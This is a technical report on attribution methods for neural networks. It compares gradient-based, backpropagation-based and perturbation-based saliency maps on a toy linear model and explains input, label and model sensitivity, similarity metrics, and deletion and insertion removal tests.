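# Input, label and model sensitivity: three separate tests of attribution methods for neural networks

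## Attribution methods and what their maps depend on

An attribution method, or saliency method, scores how much each part of an input mattered to a neural network's output. It takes a trained model, one input and one of the model's possible outputs, and returns a number for every input feature, such as each pixel of an image or each word of a text. These numbers form an attribution map, which people usually draw as a heatmap over the input. Developers want these maps to debug models and look for bias, and a doctor might want one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

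Attribution maps are hard to check because nobody has a correct map to compare them with. Even someone who knows every weight in a network has no agreed measure of how much a particular pixel mattered. Researchers therefore change the input, the label that the map explains, or the model's parameters, and check whether the map responds as it should. The map's responses to these changes are its input sensitivity, label sensitivity and model sensitivity, and a method can have one of them without the others.

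### The input, the label and the model

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. For an input $x$, it computes a score $f_c(x)$, called a logit, for each class $c$ and picks the class with the highest score. A final softmax step turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

An attribution method is a function $A(x, c, f)$ of the input $x$, the target label $c$ and the model $f$. The target label is the class whose score the map explains. It can differ from the class the model predicts. For example, one can compute the "dog" map for a picture that the model classifies as a cat. The target label is also distinct from the training label, which is an example's label in the training data.

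Most of the literature leaves $c$ out of the function's arguments. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write a method as $g(f, x)$ in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also treat it as a function of model and input, adding the class as a subscript on the model where needed. This notation works for defining a method but is awkward for testing one, because a label test changes $c$ while $x$ and $f$ stay fixed.

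Attribution methods also have their own settings, such as a noise level or patch size. A tester has to hold these fixed, or the comparison will also measure the effect of changing them.

A very small model is enough to show most of this. It has two features, two classes and no bias terms:

$$f_A(x) = 3x_1 - x_2, \qquad f_B(x) = x_1 + 2x_2$$

At $x = (2, 1)$, A scores 5 and B scores 4, so the model picks A. In a linear model, each feature adds its weight times its value to the score. The first feature adds 6 to A's score and the second subtracts 1, while each adds 2 to B's.

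Explaining a logit differs from explaining a probability. Here the softmax gives A a probability of about 0.73, and the gradient of that probability is about (0.39, −0.59). The gradient for B is the exact negative, (−0.39, 0.59), because the two probabilities sum to 1. Taking absolute values therefore makes the gradient maps for the two labels identical, whatever the model has learned. From here on, $f_c$ means the logit.

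### Methods built on the gradient

The plainest map is the gradient itself:

$$A_{\text{grad}}(x, c, f) = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

The gradient measures how fast the score changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. In the example, it is (3, −1) for A and (1, 2) for B at every input, because a linear model has a constant slope.

Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's value, $x_i \, \partial f_c / \partial x_i$, which gives (6, −1) for A and (2, 2) for B. For B, the gradient puts the second feature at twice the first, while gradient times input has them tied. Both are right, because a nudge to $x_2$ moves B's score twice as far as the same nudge to $x_1$, and the two features contributed 2 points each. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*,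 call the gradient map local and gradient times input global. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out a drawback of the multiplication in *SmoothGrad*: a pixel with value zero always scores zero. If zero encodes black, the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background never highlights the ball.

Gradients also fail where the model has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU, the most common nonlinearity in image networks, is $\max(0, z)$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, yet at $x = 2$ the function is flat and the gradient is zero. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of features, to $x$:

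$$A_{\text{IG},i}(x, c, f) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's score for the baseline is close to zero.

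In the linear example the gradient is constant along the line, so with a zero baseline integrated gradients gives (6, −1) and (2, 2), the same as gradient times input. The totals are 5 and 4, as completeness requires. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), which later sections draw on heavily, mistakenly includes an extra factor of one half in its formula for a linear model. The half appears if one differentiates the interpolated expression with respect to $x$, which brings out a stray $\alpha$, instead of evaluating the model's gradient at the interpolated point. Halved maps would add up to 2.5 and 2 instead of 5 and 4. The error doesn't affect the paper's argument, because halving every score doesn't change the map's pattern.

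The baseline does change the pattern. When it moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the map for A becomes (3, 0). The second feature now has the same value in the baseline and the input, so its attribution is zero.

SmoothGrad deals with a different complaint, that raw gradient maps look noisy. It adds random noise to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$A_{\text{SG}}(x, c, f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x}(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

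Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well on their image classifier, and that using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. On a linear model, averaging the gradients gives back the original gradient. Some versions average absolute values instead, which can give very different scores. A feature whose gradient flips between +1 and −1 from sample to sample scores about 0 in the signed version and 1 in the absolute one. Sarpong and Commey note that the signed average, unlike the absolute one, is the exact gradient of a smoothed model.

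Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps $H^k$, small grids that record where some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the class logit with respect to each grid, average it over the grid's $Z$ positions to get a weight, and add up the weighted grids:

$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial H^k_{ij}}, \qquad A_{\text{GC}}(x, c, f) = \text{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k w_k^c H^k \Big)$$

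Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where the grid is only 14 by 14 in the older networks AlexNet and VGG. It then stretches the result to the size of the image. The outer ReLU removes negative values, so the map shows no evidence against the class.

### Methods that change the backward pass

Software computes gradients by backpropagation, which starts at the output and works back layer by layer. Modified backpropagation methods keep this backward pass but replace the rule at some of the steps.

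Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes what happens at each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through if the unit was active on the way forward. The guided rule also requires the signal itself to be positive:

$$R^{(l)} = \mathbf{1}[h^{(l)} > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R^{(l+1)} > 0] \cdot R^{(l+1)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the unit's activation and $R^{(l+1)}$ is the signal from the layer above. If −3 arrives at an active unit, ordinary backpropagation passes on −3, while the guided rule passes on 0. The result is no longer the gradient of anything in the model, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided map by an upsampled Grad-CAM map to get fine detail inside the highlighted region.

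Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a different idea, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) set out in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The target class begins with relevance equal to its score and every other class with zero. Each neuron $j$ then divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they fed it. With $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ for the contribution of input $i$, and $z_j$ for the neuron's total input including its bias, the epsilon rule is:

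$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the fraction from becoming too large when $z_j$ is near zero. In the linear example, with $\epsilon = 0$, the first feature gets 6/5 of A's 5 points and the second gets −1/5 of them, so the map is again (6, −1).

That agreement extends beyond linear models. Ancona and colleagues prove that, leaving the stabiliser aside, the epsilon rule equals gradient times input on any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. If the relevance of each neuron in the layer above is its value times its gradient, $R_j = z_j g_j$, then the rule gives $R_i = \sum_j (x_i w_{ij} / z_j)\, z_j g_j = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} g_j$, which is the input's value times its own gradient. A ReLU preserves this equality because it either passes value and gradient unchanged or sets the product to zero. Sarpong and Commey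 restrict the result to networks without biases, but *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the linear step with a bias included, and the cancellation above still works if $z_j$ contains the bias. However, biases absorb some relevance, so the map no longer adds up to the score.

LRP's other rules behave differently. The alpha-beta rule splits each neuron's inputs into positive and negative contributions and weights them by $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which sum to one. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, relevance passes down only through the positive contributions. Because the rules differ, a test result for "LRP" is hard to interpret unless the tester names the rule.

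### Methods that only query the model

Black-box methods feed the model altered inputs and record its scores, so they need no gradients. Given a mask $m$ of ones and zeros, $x_m$ is the input with every feature marked 0 replaced by a reference value, often zero, grey or a blur.

Occlusion removes one feature or patch at a time and records the drop in output, $f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\text{without } i})$. The map depends a good deal on patch size. Ancona and colleagues occluded one image with grey squares, and the map centred on the main subject only when the squares were large.

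SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It averages the effect of adding feature $i$ over every order in which the $d$ features could arrive:

$$A_{\text{SHAP},i} = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \big[ f_c(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f_c(x_S) \big]$$

Here $x_S$ keeps only the features in the set $S$. An exact computation needs $2^d$ evaluations, so practical versions sample.

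LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one. It draws many masks, scores each altered input, and finds the coefficients $\phi$ that minimise

$$\sum_m \pi(m) \Big( f_c(x_m) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i m_i \Big)^2 + \Omega(\phi)$$

The weight $\pi(m)$ is larger for masks that leave the input closer to the original, and the penalty $\Omega$ is smaller for simpler answers. The regression coefficients are the attribution map. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, solves the same regression with specific weights and no penalty.

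RISE averages the scores of $N$ randomly masked inputs, counting for each feature only the masks that kept it:

$$A_{\text{RISE},i} = \frac{1}{N p} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f_c(x_{m^{(n)}})\, m_i^{(n)}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a mask keeps a given feature.

On the linear example, with zero as baseline and replacement value, the methods line up like this:

| Method | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|
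| Gradient; signed SmoothGrad | (3, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Gradient times input; integrated gradients; LRP with $\epsilon = 0$ | (6, −1) | (2, 2) |
| Occlusion; SHAP; LIME without penalty | (6, −1) | (2, 2) |
| RISE over all four masks, $p = 1/2$ | (5.5, 2) | (3, 3) |

Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM have no row because the model has no ReLU and no convolutional layer.

Unlike the other methods, RISE gives the second feature a positive attribution for A, although that feature lowers A's score. This happens because RISE measures the average score when a feature is present, rather than the difference its presence makes. Subtracting the average over all masks, which is 2.5 for A, gives (3, −0.5) and corrects the sign. On a nonlinear model, the other methods also disagree with one another.

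### Comparing two maps

Every sensitivity test ends by comparing two attribution maps. Judging by eye how alike they are is unreliable, so testers compute a similarity score.

Spearman rank correlation replaces each score in a map by its rank and correlates the two sets of ranks. It runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). For $n$ features without ties, with $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, it is:

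$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Only order counts. The gradient map (3, −1) and the gradient-times-input map (6, −1) have a rank correlation of 1.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from image processing. It slides a small window over both maps and compares the mean $\mu$, the variance $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{uv}$ of the two patches $u$ and $v$ inside it:

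$$\text{SSIM}(u, v) = \frac{(2\mu_u \mu_v + C_1)(2\sigma_{uv} + C_2)}{(\mu_u^2 + \mu_v^2 + C_1)(\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2 + C_2)}$$

The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fraction stable, and the final score is the average over all windows. Identical maps score 1. SSIM has weaknesses that matter when interpreting a parameter randomisation test.

Another score compares the histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) of two maps. "Gradient" here means the change in brightness across the drawn map, not the network's gradient. A program divides each map into cells, tallies the directions of the edges in each cell, and correlates the two maps' tallies, so the score responds to outlines. Adebayo and colleagues used scikit-image, which counts opposite directions as one, so reversing every sign in a map leaves its HOG unchanged.

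To check what zero means on these scales, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random Gaussian noise. All the scores were within 0.002 of zero. This calibrates the scores against noise, but it does not show what score to expect from two maps that share little except the outline of the same photograph.

Taking absolute values before comparing two maps can reverse the result. The maps (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have opposite signs throughout, so every feature that counts for the class in one counts against it in the other. From lowest to highest, their ranks are (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2). The squared rank differences add up to 8, so the rank correlation is 1 − 48/24 = −1. Without the signs, both maps become (3, 2, 1) and the correlation is 1.

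Dropping the sign is sometimes reasonable. Smilkov and colleagues observe that a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, though both are evidence for "ball". They found absolute maps clearer on ImageNet photographs, but the sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. In methods like LRP, the sign is part of the definition. Bach and colleagues require positive relevance to mean evidence for the class and negative relevance to mean evidence against it.

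A tester should normally compute both the signed and the absolute rank correlation, because they can differ as much on real networks as in the toy case. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of an image classifier with random ones, starting from the output layer, the signed rank correlation between the old and new integrated-gradients maps fell to zero almost immediately. The absolute correlation stayed high, and the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible in the new maps.

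## Deciding which kind of sensitivity a task needs

People often judge an attribution method by its "faithfulness", meaning how fully and accurately its heatmaps reflect the model. *Beyond Faithfulness* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) argues that this standard is too broad. A full and accurate account of a model would be a printout of its weights, which nobody could read. A heatmap is useful because it leaves most of that out. The paper compares heatmaps with test accuracy, a single number that omits much about a model but still helps people, especially alongside other measures.

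If every map omits something, users can't tell from the word "faithful" whether the omission matters to them. Guided backpropagation, for instance, passes one test of input sensitivity and fails tests of model sensitivity. Someone comparing two models needs to know about that failure, which a single overall verdict would hide.

Boggust and colleagues published a revised version in 2023 under the title *Saliency Cards*. A saliency card is a short document that records how a method works and how it has performed in tests. To decide what the cards should cover, they reviewed 25 papers that introduce methods and 33 evaluations, and settled on ten attributes. Five describe how a method works, such as how fast it runs and whether it gives the same map twice. Two describe how people perceive the map. The other three are the sensitivities:

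- A method has input sensitivity if its map reflects the model's own response to changes in the input. Changes that alter the output should show up in the map, and changes that leave it alone should not.
- It has label sensitivity if the map changes with the target label, so that it shows the features that matter for the new label.
- It has model sensitivity if the map reflects meaningful changes in the model's parameters.

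Researchers have studied the three kinds of sensitivity unevenly. Of the 33 evaluations, 15 concern input sensitivity, eight concern model sensitivity and only two concern label sensitivity. One of those two, the data randomisation test, changes the labels the model was trained on rather than the label the map explains. The 2022 version had no separate entry for label sensitivity.

### Five maps that separate the properties

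The linear model from the previous section is enough to show that a method can have any of these properties without the others. Its weights are (3, −1) for class A and (1, 2) for class B, and the input is (2, 1). Here are five ways to make a map for it, some of them deliberately bad:

1. The absolute value of each feature, $|x|$, which ignores the model completely.
2. The input times the summed absolute weights of both classes, which are (4, 3).
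3. The input times a fixed template for the class, such as the average training example of that class. Suppose the templates are (2, 1) for A and (1, 4) for B.
4. The class weights alone, which for a linear model are the gradient.
5. The input times the class weights, which is gradient times input.

The table shows the map for A, and then the map after changing only the input to (1, 3), only the target label to B, or only A's weights to (−1, 4).

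| Map | Original map for A | New input | New label | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | unchanged | unchanged |
| Input × summed absolute weights | (8, 3) | (4, 9) | unchanged | (4, 6) |
| Input × class template | (4, 1) | (2, 3) | (2, 4) | unchanged |
| Class weights | (3, −1) | unchanged | (1, 2) | (−1, 4) |
| Input × class weights | (6, −1) | (3, −3) | (2, 2) | (−2, 4) |

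Only input times class weights responds to all three changes. The remaining combinations are easy to construct. Used by themselves, the summed absolute weights respond only to the model and the templates respond only to the label, while a constant map responds to nothing. All eight combinations are therefore possible, so a tester can't infer the result of one test from the other two.

Rank correlation would not detect the change in the last map under the new input, because the first feature ranks above the second in both (6, −1) and (3, −3).

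### Why a response to the input is not enough

The table shows only whether each map changes, but input sensitivity also requires the change to match what the model does. If the model has a third feature with a value of 10 and a weight of zero for both classes, the map $|x|$ ranks that feature first, although it has no effect on the model's output. The template map can have the same error.

Multiplying by the summed absolute weights avoids this error and makes the map depend on the weights, but it loses the sign of the effect and mixes in the weights for B. When the second feature rises from 1 to 3, A's score falls by 2, while the feature's attribution rises from 3 to 9.

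The class weights seem to have the opposite problem, because they don't respond to the new input. Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments that produce a future capital of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar needs the gradient, which consists of the weights and is almost ten times larger for the second investment. Someone asking where the final capital came from needs gradient times input. If the investor has already put \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second, these products are \$105,000 and \$10,000, so most of the capital came from the first.

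An experiment on photographs shows that an attribution map can easily seem to reveal what a model has learned when it mostly reflects the picture. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the data, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the class. In a second version, half of the images had the watermark, regardless of class, and in a third, none did.

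The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, a measure of classification performance where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. The networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both kinds of test image.

Clark and colleagues then measured how strongly five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, highlighted the watermark's area. All five highlighted it strongly for all three groups of networks. Whether the test image contained the watermark accounted for more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been a clue during training accounted for at most 3%. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a model at all.

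Some of the highlighting may be correct. The networks that had never seen a watermark scored 0.90 on clean images and between 0.85 and 0.87 on the sets with watermarks, so the watermark affected their output. A map can rightly highlight a feature that disturbs a model, even if the feature carries no information about the true class. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which would hide a difference in sign between the groups. But a user who saw the watermark highlighted in one of these maps would have had no good reason to conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. The user would first need to show that the map differed from one for a network that hadn't learned the shortcut.

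### Matching the property to the task

Boggust and colleagues give examples of tasks that need different kinds of sensitivity. A fairness audit needs input sensitivity. An auditor might change only the applicant's gender on a loan application and see whether the model's score changes. The attribution map should give gender some importance if the score changes and none if the model ignores gender. A method like $|x|$ could give gender importance even when the model ignores it, which would make a fair model look biased.

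Comparing how one antibody binds to different targets requires label sensitivity and at least some model sensitivity. Suppose a biologist has a model that predicts how well an antibody binds to each of several targets, and wants to know which parts of the antibody matter for each one. Only the target label changes, while the input and model stay the same. Multiplying by summed absolute weights would produce the same map for every target. The template method would produce different maps, but the differences would come from the templates rather than the model, so the biologist would learn nothing about how the model distinguishes the targets.

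A developer who wants to see how a network changes during training compares its maps from different epochs (passes through the training data). The input and the label stay fixed while the weights change, so the method needs model sensitivity. With $|x|$ or the template method, the developer would see identical maps and might conclude that the network had learned nothing between epochs. The same applies to comparing a model with a fine-tuned copy.

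For other tasks, one of the properties is unnecessary. If someone wants to know which features a model uses for any of its classes, perhaps so they can stop collecting the rest, the summed absolute weights are a sensible choice. They fail a label test, but that doesn't matter here because the question isn't about a particular label.

Even when the label matters, users can ask different questions about it. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih Tzu?", and both from the broader "Why dog?" Fur texture may separate a husky from a Shih Tzu without helping to explain why the picture shows a dog and not a cat. In the linear example, the map for "Why A?" is (6, −1), and the map for "Why A and not B?" is the difference between the two class maps, (6, −1) − (2, 2) = (4, −3). The entries of this difference add up to 1,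 which is A's lead over B. The second feature, which hardly matters in the first map, matters a lot in the second. A tester therefore has to choose which question the map should answer before deciding how much it should change with the label.

To find out what users want, Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people, including researchers, computational biologists and a radiologist. They explained each attribute with a definition and an example, and discussed how much it mattered for the person's own work. They did not ask the radiologist, who was unfamiliar with machine learning, about the three sensitivities. The other eight rated them as follows:

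| Property | Called it essential | Called it unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| Input sensitivity | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Label sensitivity | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Model sensitivity | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Eight people are too few to rank the properties, and a different mix of jobs could easily reverse the order. The useful result is their disagreement. Two did not need input sensitivity, which researchers have tested most, and none dismissed label sensitivity, which has the fewest tests.

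The users also had needs beyond the sensitivities. Two of them wanted a method that was fast and worked on any model without access to its internals, but none of the methods in the review offered both. For the 2022 version, Boggust and colleagues had interviewed three radiologists about chest X-rays and found that radiologists use background noise to judge how uncertain a measurement is. A clean, sparse map, which developers usually treat as an improvement, could therefore make radiologists too confident.

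### Measures with similar names

In this literature, "sensitivity" refers to several unrelated measures. Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom Sensitivity(a) says that if an input and a baseline differ in a single feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. A companion axiom, Sensitivity(b), requires a zero attribution for any feature that the model's function doesn't depend on. Ancona and colleagues' Sensitivity-n requires the attributions of any set of $n$ features to add up to the change in output caused by removing the whole set.

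Max-sensitivity measures a different property, which this report calls stability. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines max-sensitivity as the largest change in the map that a small change in the input can cause. A low value is good, because people would distrust maps that differ widely for nearly identical inputs.

| Name | What it measures | Good result |
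|---|---|---|
| Input sensitivity | Whether the map reflects the model's response to input changes | A match |
| Sensitivity(a) | Attribution of a single changed feature that alters the output | Not zero |
| Sensitivity(b) | Attribution of a feature that the model ignores | Zero |
| Sensitivity-n | Gap between the summed attributions of $n$ features and the effect of removing them | No gap |
| Max-sensitivity | Largest change in the map under small input changes | Low |

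The five toy maps show how much these measures differ. With a zero baseline, $|x|$ satisfies Sensitivity(a) without using the model at all, because any non-zero feature gets a non-zero score. It fails Sensitivity(b) if the model gives any feature zero weight.

Sensitivity-n is harder to satisfy. Setting the first feature to zero lowers A's score from 5 to −1, a drop of 6. Input times class weights also gives that feature 6, while the class weights alone give it 3 and $|x|$ gives it 2.

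Max-sensitivity produces nearly the reverse order. For input changes of size up to $r$, the class weights get the best possible score, 0, and $|x|$ scores $r$. Input times class weights, the only map that responded to all three changes, comes last with $3r$. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant map gets the best possible score, so they pair max-sensitivity with a measure of how well the map predicts changes in the output. Saying that a method "has low sensitivity" could therefore be praise or criticism, depending on which measure the writer used.

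The confusion extends beyond the word "sensitivity". *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts evaluation measures for explanations from 362 publications into 41 groups and compares the criteria in 30 earlier reviews. One review used only faithfulness, robustness and complexity, while others used a list of twelve properties. Only two of the 30 treated randomisation as a separate criterion. Two reviews may therefore use entirely different tests to score a method's "faithfulness".

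### Whether some tests are minimum requirements

Sundararajan and colleagues present Sensitivity(a) and a second axiom, implementation invariance, as conditions that every attribution method must satisfy, rather than properties for users to choose between. Implementation invariance requires two networks that give the same output for every input to have identical maps, even if their weights or architectures differ. Otherwise, the maps would depend on details that don't affect what the network does. This is also why the definition of model sensitivity refers to *meaningful* changes in the parameters.

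Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because, when an experiment went badly, they could not tell whether the cause was the altered data, the model or the attribution method. Sarpong and Commey take a similar position on randomisation tests, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient. On this view, a method that fails such a test is defective, whatever the user intends to do with it.

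One reply is that axioms leave important choices open. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), which gives an output of 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally, and they concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. The choice is less subjective once there is a task. Integrated gradients is more helpful to someone who wants to raise the output slightly, because they have to raise $x_1$. Someone who wants to know which inputs are necessary for the result should prefer the equal split, because setting either number to zero would reduce the output to zero.

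Satisfying axioms also doesn't guarantee that a method will help with a given task. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing on some well-defined tasks, such as finding features that a model relies on spuriously. A method is linear if its map for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of the two models' maps. The proof leaves open whether a method must satisfy the axioms to be useful.

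Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, found some support for both sides. They asked 35 experts and 32 end users to rate, on a five-point scale, how important 12 qualities of explanations were for various tasks. The ratings depended significantly on the task. Experts ranked stability second for improving a model, with an average of 4.27, but sixth for auditing one, with 3.83. Yet faithfulness ranked first overall in both groups, with averages of 4.30 and 4.38.

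That agreement is less informative than it looks, because Liao and colleagues defined faithfulness as being truthful to how the AI gives recommendations, and few people would call that unimportant. The ratings show that users want maps to be true to the model, but a tester still has to decide whether to check this by changing the input, the label or the weights.

A map must depend on the model to support any claim about it, though the amount and kind of dependence needed can vary with the task. A user can sometimes do without label sensitivity, and the investment example shows that a map can be useful without changing when the input does. It is harder to find a use for a map that doesn't depend on the model. Boggust and colleagues suggest that someone who cares more about comparing inputs than comparing models might reasonably choose guided backpropagation despite its poor model sensitivity.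 However, $|x|$, which ignores the model, also changes from one input to the next, and comparing its maps reveals only how the inputs differ. Anyone who follows their suggestion should first check that the maps track the model's response to those inputs.

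## Testing input changes that alter the model's output

If changing a feature alters a model's output, an input-sensitive attribution map should assign importance to that feature. Researchers check this by proving that a method satisfies an axiom, or by removing features from real inputs and measuring how the output changes.

### Sensitivity(a) and completeness

The axiom Sensitivity(a) covers the simplest case, where the input differs from the baseline in only one feature. If the output also differs, that feature must receive a nonzero score. The gradient violates this axiom on the earlier function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output is 1 higher at the input 2 than at the baseline 0, but the gradient at 2 is 0. Gradient times input is therefore also 0 and violates the axiom too.

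Integrated gradients passes this test. Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 until $x$ reaches 1 and 0 after that, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which accounts for the whole rise in output. The method's attributions always add up to the whole difference in output, a property called completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues derive Sensitivity(a) from completeness. If only one feature differs from the baseline and the output changes, that feature's attribution must equal the entire change, so it can't be zero. This only follows if the unchanged features score zero. Integrated gradients meets that condition because it multiplies each feature's score by $x_i - x'_i$, but another method could be complete and still attribute the change to the wrong feature.

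The axioms allow many different attribution maps. For example, $f(x) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 1). Both features differ from the baseline, so Sensitivity(a) doesn't apply and a map of (0, 0) wouldn't violate it. Occlusion produces that map, because removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1. Integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2.

Completeness fixes the total but not how a method divides it among features. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, note that a map with the same score for every pixel can satisfy several of the usual axioms and still be useless. They conclude that we cannot tell from axioms alone whether a method ranks features correctly; the method has to be tested on a model.

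### How a removal test works

A removal test turns a map into a ranking and checks the ranking against the model:

1. Compute the map and rank the features by their scores.
2. Replace the top-ranked feature, or group of features, with a value meant to carry no information.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record the output for the target label.
4. Repeat until nothing is left, and compute the area under the resulting curve.

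The deletion test replaces an input's top-ranked features first and measures the area under the curve of the model's output. If the attribution map is right, the output falls quickly and the area is small. The insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores the top-ranked ones first, so a large area is good. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced both tests in 2018, together with the attribution method RISE.

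Consider the model $f(x) = x_1 + 4x_2 + 2x_3$ at the input (6, 1, 1), where it scores 12. Gradient times input gives (6, 4, 2) and ranks the features 1, 2, 3. The gradient is (1, 4, 2) and ranks them 2, 3, 1. Replacing features with zero gives these curves:

| Test and map | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, gradient times input | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4.67 |
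| Deletion, gradient | 12 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Insertion, gradient times input | 0 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 7.33 |
| Insertion, gradient | 0 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 5.33 |

The areas come from the trapezoidal rule, which counts the first and last values at half weight. For the top row, the area is (6 + 6 + 2 + 0)/3. Gradient times input performs best in both tests.

Region perturbation is an older version of the same idea. Bach and colleagues flipped the pixels of black-and-white images in order of relevance, and Samek and colleagues extended this to square regions of colour images. Their score averages the drop in output over $L$ steps and is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For one image, it is:

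$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big( f_c(x^{(0)}) - f_c(x^{(k)}) \big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ removals. In the example, gradient times input scores (6 + 10 + 12)/4 = 7 and the gradient scores 5.5. A higher score is better, because a larger area over the curve means a smaller area under it.

Some testers remove the least important features first, in which case a good map should keep the output high for as long as possible. With the same replacement value, this test uses the same altered inputs as the insertion test in reverse order, so it gives the same area. The name "deletion" can mislead, because *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses it for removal from least to most relevant and treats a higher area as better. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, write that the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area when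 the replacement is the same. That holds for their formula, which removes the least important features first, but not for the usual deletion test.

Computing one complete curve for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would take about 50,000 runs of the model, so testers take larger steps. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses 128 levels. Møller and colleagues show that averaging the curve's values at randomly chosen steps gives the correct area on average.

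The area also doesn't show the curve's shape. In an experiment on two image classifiers, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found that integrated gradients caused by far the fastest initial drop, but its curve then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a network, and reports no such problem for occlusion or LRP. A steep initial drop can therefore mean that changing the pixels the map ranked highest disrupted the network's output without removing the object from the picture.

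### Choices that change the result

Suppose the tester in the three-feature example replaces features with their training-data averages, (5, 0, 0). Removing a feature now changes the score by its weight times its distance from the average, which is 1, 4 and 2 for the three features. The deletion curve for gradient times input becomes 12, 11, 7, 5, with an area of 8.83. The gradient's curve is 12, 8, 6, 5, with an area of 7.5, so the gradient now scores better, even though the model, the input and both maps are unchanged.

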